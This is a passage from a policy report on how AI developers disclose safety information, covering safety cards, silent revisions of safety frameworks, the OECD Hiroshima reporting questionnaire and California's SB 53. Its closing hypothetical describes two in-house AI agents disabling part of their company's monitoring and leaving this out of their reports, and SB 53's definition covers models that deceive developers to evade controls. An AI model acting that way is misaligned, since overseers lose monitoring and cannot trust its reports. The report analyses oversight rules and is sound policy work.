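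The figure of 376 is probably too high, because the analysis relied on keywords, and those for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that only mentions a model's reasoning capabilities could therefore count as discussing these risks. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation, so user demand doesn't seem to be improving it.

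Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. Developers would use it to report how a model responds to disguised or repeated harmful requests, how many test questions they used, who judged the answers, and what they did not test. This would make empty warnings easier to spot, though a developer could still leave the difficult boxes blank.

Test results often lack basic details as well. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, on all kinds of benchmarks rather than just safety tests. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one detail that others would need to repeat the test, such as a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold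 about half the time. A single score from a developer is therefore weak evidence, even if the developer is honest.

### What people cannot do without a report

A regulator that relies on public documents can't check whether a developer followed its own safety framework until the developer publishes test results to compare with its thresholds. Late publication also leaves the regulator less time to prepare. If officials had known in March 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, they could have warned hospitals or power companies several weeks earlier.

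On the day Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, businesses considering it could compare its coding scores with those of its rivals, but they couldn't compare its safety. They could run their own safety tests, but few have the expertise to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. The April report didn't make the comparison much easier, because Google had measured the model's safety only against its own older model.

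Safety teams at rival companies lose a chance to check their own work. Google's May report includes a score on RE-Bench, a published test of AI research skills that other developers can run on their own models. It also shows that Gemini solved 2 of 5 challenges on acting stealthily and 2 of 11 on understanding its own situation. A rival with a similarly capable model could have used these results to decide what to test more thoroughly, and the cybersecurity alert would have been an obvious place to start.

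## Safety frameworks that change without notice

A test result shows whether a developer kept its word only if readers know what the developer promised to do about it. Those promises are in its safety framework, and developers rewrite their frameworks fairly often. They may have good reasons, since a rule for a 2023 chatbot may not suit a model that can run code for hours. METR found that all twelve of the frameworks in existence in December 2025 had a policy on updates. (None of the twelve listed multi-agent risks among the threats it covered.)

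The trouble comes when a developer changes a promise without telling anyone. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens.

### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, and everything each company published about each revision. Only seven of the developers had released more than one version. Between them they had made 19 revisions, and they told readers about the changes in four ways:

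- a redline, which is a copy of the text with every insertion and deletion marked (five revisions, all by Anthropic)
- a changelog that lists changes one by one (six)
- a description in prose, usually in an announcement (four)
- nothing at all (four, all by xAI)

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these revisions. A commitment is any statement that the company will or may do something, from "must" to "could consider". Zhu looked for a counterpart in the new version for each commitment in the old one, then looked for commitments that appeared only in the new version.

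A material change is a revision that alters what a commitment requires the developer to do. Under Zhu's rules, a revision is material if it changes what the commitment covers, the threshold or event that triggers it, who has to act, how firm the wording is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens after a given result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but usually not if it begins with "for example".

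Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change.

| Label | What the reader would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | That something in this area changed, but not what or in which direction | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence"; it had gone from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve |
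| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access with an optional clause on outside evaluation, and mentioned this in none of its 12 changelog items |

### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's own account does not identify. It has two forms, because a partly announced change could reasonably count either way:

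Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made the largest revision to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0. In version 2.2 (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In version 3.0 (2026), it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

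Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2, and only nine survived without a material change. The other 60 and 26 new commitments make 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27:

Strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.67

Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.31

Anthropic announced the most important change, the end of its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It partly announced a change to the timing of tests. Anthropic used to commit to a full assessment after six months of improvements or when a model became notably better on relevant tests, which it defined as a fourfold increase in a measure of effective computing power. When it announced version 3.0, it said it would publish a risk report every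 three to six months, but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

In version 3.0 Anthropic also promises to record the differences between versions in its changelog. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long. In it, Anthropic calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

### Results for all the revisions

| Revision | Form of the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
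|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company), 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
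| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu had nothing to compare with the text. This means that the least open company doesn't affect the average. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be higher:

(252 + 88) ÷ (392 + 88) = 340 ÷ 480 ≈ 0.71

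The lenient rate would rise from 30% to 43%.

Zhu also found that 306 existing commitments changed materially across all twelve revisions, and that 230 of these (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counted 54 commitments as weaker that became weaker in one way and stronger in another. Excluding them, the share is 70%.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. When these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. But a new commitment may not make up for a lost one. In version 3.0 of its framework, for example, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and added promises to publish plans and risk reports.

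Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how a small edit can make a commitment harder to enforce. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu emphasises the lost number, without which outsiders have little to measure against. The loss of "can" may matter even more, because a model that could speed up research this much no longer counts until someone has used it to do so.

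Companies disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out either kind of change completely, but they were more often vague about the weakenings they did mention. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, two of them OpenAI's.

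Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The first is that nobody in a specialised organisation sees everything that is going on, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The people who write a changelog would then record the changes they had in mind and miss the others. The second is that organisations make their conduct look better to outsiders than it is. Zhu thinks the second fits better, because only it predicts that companies will be less clear about changes that weaken their frameworks.

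Zhu acknowledges that this isn't evidence that anyone hid a change on purpose. Staff may be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on. The similar lenient rates also count against deliberate hiding, since a company that wanted to hide a weakening would do better not to mention it.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Other runs of Claude repeated the coding using Zhu's rules, which can show that the rules give consistent results but not that an independent person would agree with them. It is also awkward that Claude helped to judge its own maker's documents. Anthropic's rates are neither the best nor the worst in the table, but a second human coder would be more reassuring, and Zhu has published the materials that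 person would need.

Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

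This weakness affects the strict rate, which depends on that distinction. On the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the effect seems small. The lenient rate moved much more during the study, from 53% before Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries to 30% at the end, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. It is fairly safe to conclude that companies clearly identify fewer than half of the changes to their commitments, but less safe to say how many they don't mention at all.

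The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company deletes a sentence promising to test for three dangers and says only that it has "refined" its testing, that could count as one partly announced change or three. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. This method favors the companies, because it treats a whole section as announced if the company clearly identified even one of the changes in it.

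Some individual judgements are debatable too. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Zhu counts as a silent weakening. But Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances. Anthropic could argue that the commitment survived in another form, but if Zhu is right, the changelog was misleading as well as incomplete.

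There are no comparable figures for other industries, so it isn't clear whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

### Why developers loosened their commitments

Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old policy:

- It was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
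- Governments had acted slowly, and their priorities had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added in the policy itself that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It kept two narrower promises to delay, one if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, and the other if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

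The argument about competitors has some force, but every developer can make it about the others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives a less familiar reason for changing it. He says it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in. But if strict promises discourage companies from reporting test results honestly, a looser framework could leave outsiders better informed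 about the models.

In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, shortly after missing the three-month deadline by three days. It made the change because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises a sharper focus and "stronger requirements", but Zhu found that the revision weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed. OpenAI did announce one of the most controversial changes, which lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the revision, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

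A count of weaker commitments can also miss overall improvements to the document. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new version better explains how tests and safeguards fit together. But the post also argues that the new version commits OpenAI to little, because most of it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision of its safety framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new version will combine safeguards for training and deployment.

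Developers can also raise their standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so it could first meet stricter safety and security requirements.

### Why a marked-up text works better than a long explanation

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 is thoughtful and fairly long, but it leaves out most of the changes. It explains why the company loosened its commitments, but a reader can't rely on it to check whether a particular promise still exists.

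Zhu found little connection between the length of an account and the strict rate (a rank correlation of -0.24). The number of separate items a company listed was more strongly linked to the strict rate (-0.58), but with only eight revisions this could easily be chance. The word counts are also doubtful. Zhu gives 14,274 words for Anthropic's account of version 3.0, but the announcement has only about 2,000, so the count must include other pages.

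Listing more items doesn't help if they are vague. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items for revisions of similar size, but Microsoft's strict rate was 86% and Google DeepMind's was 48%. Microsoft could have fully announced the change to its update interval by adding "from six months to twelve".

A redline shows every change to a text, however the company describes it and whether or not the company mentions it. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the change on its version list as two minor updates that did not significantly alter the substance, plus small edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened commitments and one of which added a commitment. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written accounts omitted one and were vague about another. The omitted change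 affects which in-house models a risk report must cover, and outsiders have little other information on that subject.

But a redline doesn't show which edits matter. This one marked 15 passages, six of which were purely editorial, and readers had to work out for themselves whether the others made the policy stricter or looser. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, almost every line might be crossed out, and a list of changed commitments would be easier to use. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions but not for that one. (Zhu's text refers to seven revisions, but the paper's own list has eight.)

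### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the EU both have rules on revising a framework. Zhu proposes going further.

| | What the developer must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The new framework and a justification, after any "material modification" | Publication within 30 days |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed; a review of the framework at least every 12 months | Each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
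| Zhu's proposal | A list of every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text | None specified |

A developer could meet the California duty just by explaining well why it changed its framework. The EU code is more demanding, because a changelog must cover how the framework changed, but a line such as "adjusting the update cadence" might be enough. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five after, but the revisions are too few, and the companies too different, to show whether the law had any effect.

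The law may not apply to the best-known frameworks. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains voluntary. California's requirement that companies justify changes therefore probably didn't cover version 3.0 of the policy, the largest revision Zhu studied.

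In its compliance document, Anthropic commits to providing a changelog as well as a justification for changes, which is more than California requires. But in June 2026 it wrote in that document that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", without saying whether it had raised or lowered the threshold. Readers can't find out by comparing versions, because Anthropic has removed the three earlier ones from the site that hosted them.

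Zhu's proposal would fix the vague entries, but it leaves open who decides what is material. Anthropic called its April 2026 updates minor, but Zhu counted five material changes in them. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the new duty automatically, but the duty calls for the direction of a change, which a redline doesn't give. Requiring both, along with public copies of old versions, would be better. Developers could then explain what they think changed, and anyone could check. The AI Office could start without a new law, since it already receives the updates and could calculate the rate for every company that has signed the code.

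### Changes that a comparison of versions misses

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, runs a site called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents as they happen, including edits the companies didn't announce. It doesn't calculate how often these edits happen, but it covers more than safety frameworks. For example, the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 commitments to the White House from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. One was a commitment to share information with other companies and governments about managing AI risks.

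A company can also edit a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way, most with trivial corrections. But by 28 March 2025 Meta had narrowed version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. The Seoul commitments, which Meta had signed, do cover such models. The silent revision rate excludes these edits because it compares only versions with different labels.

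Watchtower also tracks whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, xAI a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models. Zhu's comparison shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no explanation.

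A developer can change what a commitment means without editing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at this rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. A redline would not have shown the change, because OpenAI had changed only its reading of the text.

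## Voluntary reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process

Each developer writes its safety framework in its own format, which makes the promises hard to compare. The G7 countries have tried a single questionnaire on how organisations manage AI risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the scheme and publishes the answers.

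### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That October they agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks before release, reporting publicly on what systems can and can't do, and funding safety research.

The code came with no way of telling whether anyone followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento gave the OECD the job of creating one. According to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, 20 organisations from 10 countries tried out a draft that summer, and the OECD launched the finished questionnaire on 7 February 2025. (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that wants enforceable AI laws.)

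The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. Nearly all of them call for an answer in the reporting organisation's own words.

| Section | One of the questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How do you define and classify AI risks? |
| Risk management and information security | How do test results affect what you do about a risk? |
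| Transparency reporting | Do you publish reports on what your systems can do and where they fall short? |
| Governance and incident management | Do you train staff in managing risks? |
| Content authentication | How do users know that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Research and investment | How do you advance research on safety, security and fairness? |
| Human and global interests | Do you help people learn what AI can and can't do? |

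An organisation fills in the form online and confirms that its answers are accurate. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information, but someone else would have to discover the error first.

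### Who took part in the first round

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology published a review of the scheme. The review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), counted 24 organisations that had submitted reports. The OECD counts 25, because the Indian company Infosys submitted its report at the end of December. Nine of the 24 were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten.

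Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted reports, as did most of Japan's big telecoms and technology groups, a tiny German consultancy and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, only the three with the highest grades submitted reports.

Three of those six are Chinese and were probably ineligible. Participating organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China does not appear to qualify. Not submitting a report doesn't prove that a company is secretive. IBM didn't submit one, though it supports the process as a member of its Partners' Community and came first in the transparency index. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire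 filled it in.

### Two answers to the same question

The first question in 2025 was how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. In response, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the two capability levels, High and Critical, at which the company's safety framework requires safeguards. It also lists eight kinds of risk, including misleading output, help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, loss of privacy, and bias. None of the eight is specifically about AI agents interacting with each other.

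The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one sentence that refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its website. Those pages may well contain more than OpenAI's answer, and it is reasonable to avoid repeating them. But Anthropic can edit them at any time, so someone who reads them today can't be sure of seeing what was there in April 2025.

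That first section of the form has eight questions. The two companies' answers can be compared directly on only one, a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Both answered yes.

### What companies gained and what readers got

Bogen and colleagues read all the reports, collected 110 responses to a survey, and interviewed developers, deployers, civil-society groups and people who had helped design the framework.

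The main benefit to companies seems to have been internal. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants said the exercise helped them coordinate departments and settle who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues add that it can expose gaps and bring scattered policies together. Some small firms also used their reports to advertise their compliance expertise. It is less clear how much companies changed. The survey included a question on whether writing the report had prompted new internal policies, but the review gives no tally of the answers.

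Readers benefited less from the reporting. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to answer yes without saying much about how. On privacy, for example, they mentioned a policy but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of training data. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Most didn't clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out.

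The reports also cover different things. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Some had been unsure which to cover, and OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* lists "Should we talk about specific AI models, or company-wide policy?" among participants' questions. Eight organisations wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or other approach.

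A report's length is a poor guide to its content. In Bogen and colleagues' list, Anthropic's report has 10 pages, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. The second longest, at 43 pages, is from the Canadian outsourcing firm TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

The review found that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to provide it. They refer readers to their own system cards and safety frameworks instead. Smaller organisations with fewer documents to link to were more likely to answer in the form itself.

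The OECD's summaries have the same weakness as the reports, because they rely on the companies' own descriptions. The OECD found that all of the first 19 participants used several layers of measures to manage risk, such as technical safeguards and monitoring, but this finding is not evidence that the measures work.

The review also has limits. Bogen and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, and researchers were the largest group. About half of respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness among companies at large is probably lower. Brookings also discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its donors, and that one of the reviewers, Joshua Meltzer, has since joined Amazon Web Services. The review shows no obvious sign of favoring large companies because of these ties.

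### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Participants in the first round had asked for structured answers and for modules suited to different roles, and the revision comes close to providing both. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, most with boxes to tick and space for explanations.

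Organisations now begin by stating whether they are model developers, application developers (which build products on top of models), deployers, or some combination. This tells readers whether a company is writing as a developer or a deployer, unless it selects both. Everyone gets the same form, but symbols show which questions the OECD recommends for each role. For instance, it recommends the question about sources of training data only to model developers, and the question about monitoring after release to all three.

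The largest additions concern AI agents. The OECD now asks:

- whether the organisation develops or deploys agents, and how it controls them, for example by limiting the tools they can use or requiring human approval for sensitive actions
- whether it can interrupt an agent or withdraw its authority once it is in use
- whether it tells users when a system is acting on their behalf, such as by making a purchase
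- whether it assesses risks from interactions among several agents and, if so, how it does this

Outsiders can learn almost nothing about multi-agent risks from corporate documents or the two scorecards, but the Hiroshima reporting form has a box for companies to tick if they assess these risks. The OECD's next analysis could therefore count the organisations that say they do and include their explanations of how.

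The change on systemic risks is smaller than it looks, because the first version already had a question about how companies work with others to reduce them. The new question refers to risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" and lists possible partners, from regulators to auditors. Organisations tick the partners they work with and describe examples, but they don't have to identify any cascading risk they have found.

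The OECD didn't adopt all of the reviewers' ideas. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports include quantitative measures and clearly show which parts an independent auditor had checked. The new form has a field for the tools and metrics a company uses, but it has no field for the company's scores and no place to mark an answer as audited. Companies can list the research areas they fund without stating how much they spend. The only question about spending is optional and concerns the cost of compliance.

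### How to complete the form without naming a risk

A company can fill in version 2.0 without naming any of the AI risks it faces, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan:

1. For the question on how it classifies AI risks, the bank ticks "Maintain an internal taxonomy". It doesn't have to publish the taxonomy.
2. For the question on when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, it describes how its risk committee makes decisions. It may add examples of dangerous uses, but this is optional.
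3. For the question on how it manages risks, it fills in a table with one row for each stage in the life of an AI system. Beside "Verify and validate" it writes "red teaming", which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Even if all three answers were true and complete, a reader wouldn't know whether the bank's list includes discrimination against loan applicants, or whether the red team looks for it.

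Some questions do link a measure to a risk, because they cover only one kind of risk. For example, a company that ticks encryption under privacy shows that it uses encryption to protect privacy. The form has similar questions on copyright, cybersecurity and agents, but none on misalignment or fraud. The OECD could fill most of this gap by adding a column to the table for the risk each measure is meant to reduce.

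### The 2026 reports

The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next analysis. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. These are the totals from the OECD's list at the end of November:

| Based in | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
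| Elsewhere | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Sixteen organisations reported in both years, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. The 19 newcomers included the Canadian model developer Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP. Encouragement from a company's own government seems to matter a good deal. French reports jumped in the year France held the G7 presidency, and Japan, where the process began, had supplied the most reports in 2025.

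Pledges did not reliably predict who would report. At the May launch, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use the new form. About 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November, but Amazon and Mistral did not. Anthropic reported although it was not named in May.

Nine organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again. The OECD's rules allow it to delist organisations that go more than a year without reporting, but all nine 2025 reports were still on its site. The OECD had not published its analysis of the new reports by early December.

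### Whether a voluntary scheme is enough

A voluntary scheme can reach organisations that no law on frontier developers would cover, such as a transport operator or a firm with five employees. Reports from very small firms suggest that joining takes fairly few resources. Sixty-six countries and regions supported the Hiroshima process by March 2026, but Bogen and colleagues found that organisations in 13 of the supporting countries, including Kenya and Indonesia, weren't eligible to report.

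A common set of questions also spreads a common vocabulary. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026), a guide for organisations thinking of taking part, defines terms such as "guardrails" and draws on what the first participants wrote. A small company that has never written an AI policy could learn a lot from this, even if nobody reads its report.

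The case for the scheme as a form of oversight is much weaker. The OECD (2026) describes the reports as "comparable information", but many readers found them difficult to compare. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Yet a company gains little reputation from good practice if readers can't tell it from bad. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies with gaps to hide may resist better comparisons for the same reason.

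Tick boxes will make the answers easier to count but not more reliable. Z.ai's claims about its emergency measures, for example, are unverified. An honest company that ticks "Not currently implemented" for its controls on agents looks worse than a rival that exaggerates, and perhaps worse than one that never reports.

Most importantly, participation is voluntary, so a regulator can't use the scheme to find the developers that do least about AI risks. Those developers can stay out, which they couldn't do under a law like California's. CAIDP welcomed the first reports but argued in June 2025 that the G7 should turn the principles behind them into enforceable law.

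Short of that, Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. This would give Meta and xAI a commercial reason to take part, but also give every company a stronger reason to make its answers look good. The buyers and funders would therefore need to check the answers, which the OECD does not do.

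## California's reporting law and the incidents that stay confidential

The OECD's questionnaire is voluntary, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is binding on the largest AI developers. Since 1 January 2026, it has required them to publish some information about their safety work and to send other information, including incident reports, to the state in confidence.

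### Who has to report what

Under the law, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| What the company must provide | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
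|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | The public | Review at least once a year |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All | The public | By the day of release |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part outside evaluators played | Large | The public | By the day of release |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use | Large | The state, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
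| A report of any critical safety incident | All | The state, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovering it |

Reports to the state go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore doesn't cover discrimination, which is the risk large companies acknowledge most often, or some multi-agent risks. For example,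 if many companies' trading agents crashed the stock market, the losses would not count, because the law excludes falls in the value of shares.

A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
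4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth can apply when there has been no harm.

Companies can black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require them to send the full text to the state.

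The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report something, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine for neglecting them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill also sets no standards for what companies disclose. A company can therefore limit its risk of a violation by committing to little in its framework.

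### One invented incident

Suppose a large developer called Alder uses two AI agents in-house, one to write code and one to check it. Both run on a model that Alder hasn't released. On 2 March 2026 an engineer finds that the agents have been switching off part of the company's monitoring system and leaving this out of their reports. Nobody is hurt, and no data has left the company.

Alder first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Only the fourth definition could fit. The agents deceived their developer during ordinary work, but Alder's lawyers could reasonably decide either way on whether switching off some monitoring shows a materially higher risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. If they decide it doesn't, Alder doesn't have to file an incident report, and outsiders will probably never hear about what happened.

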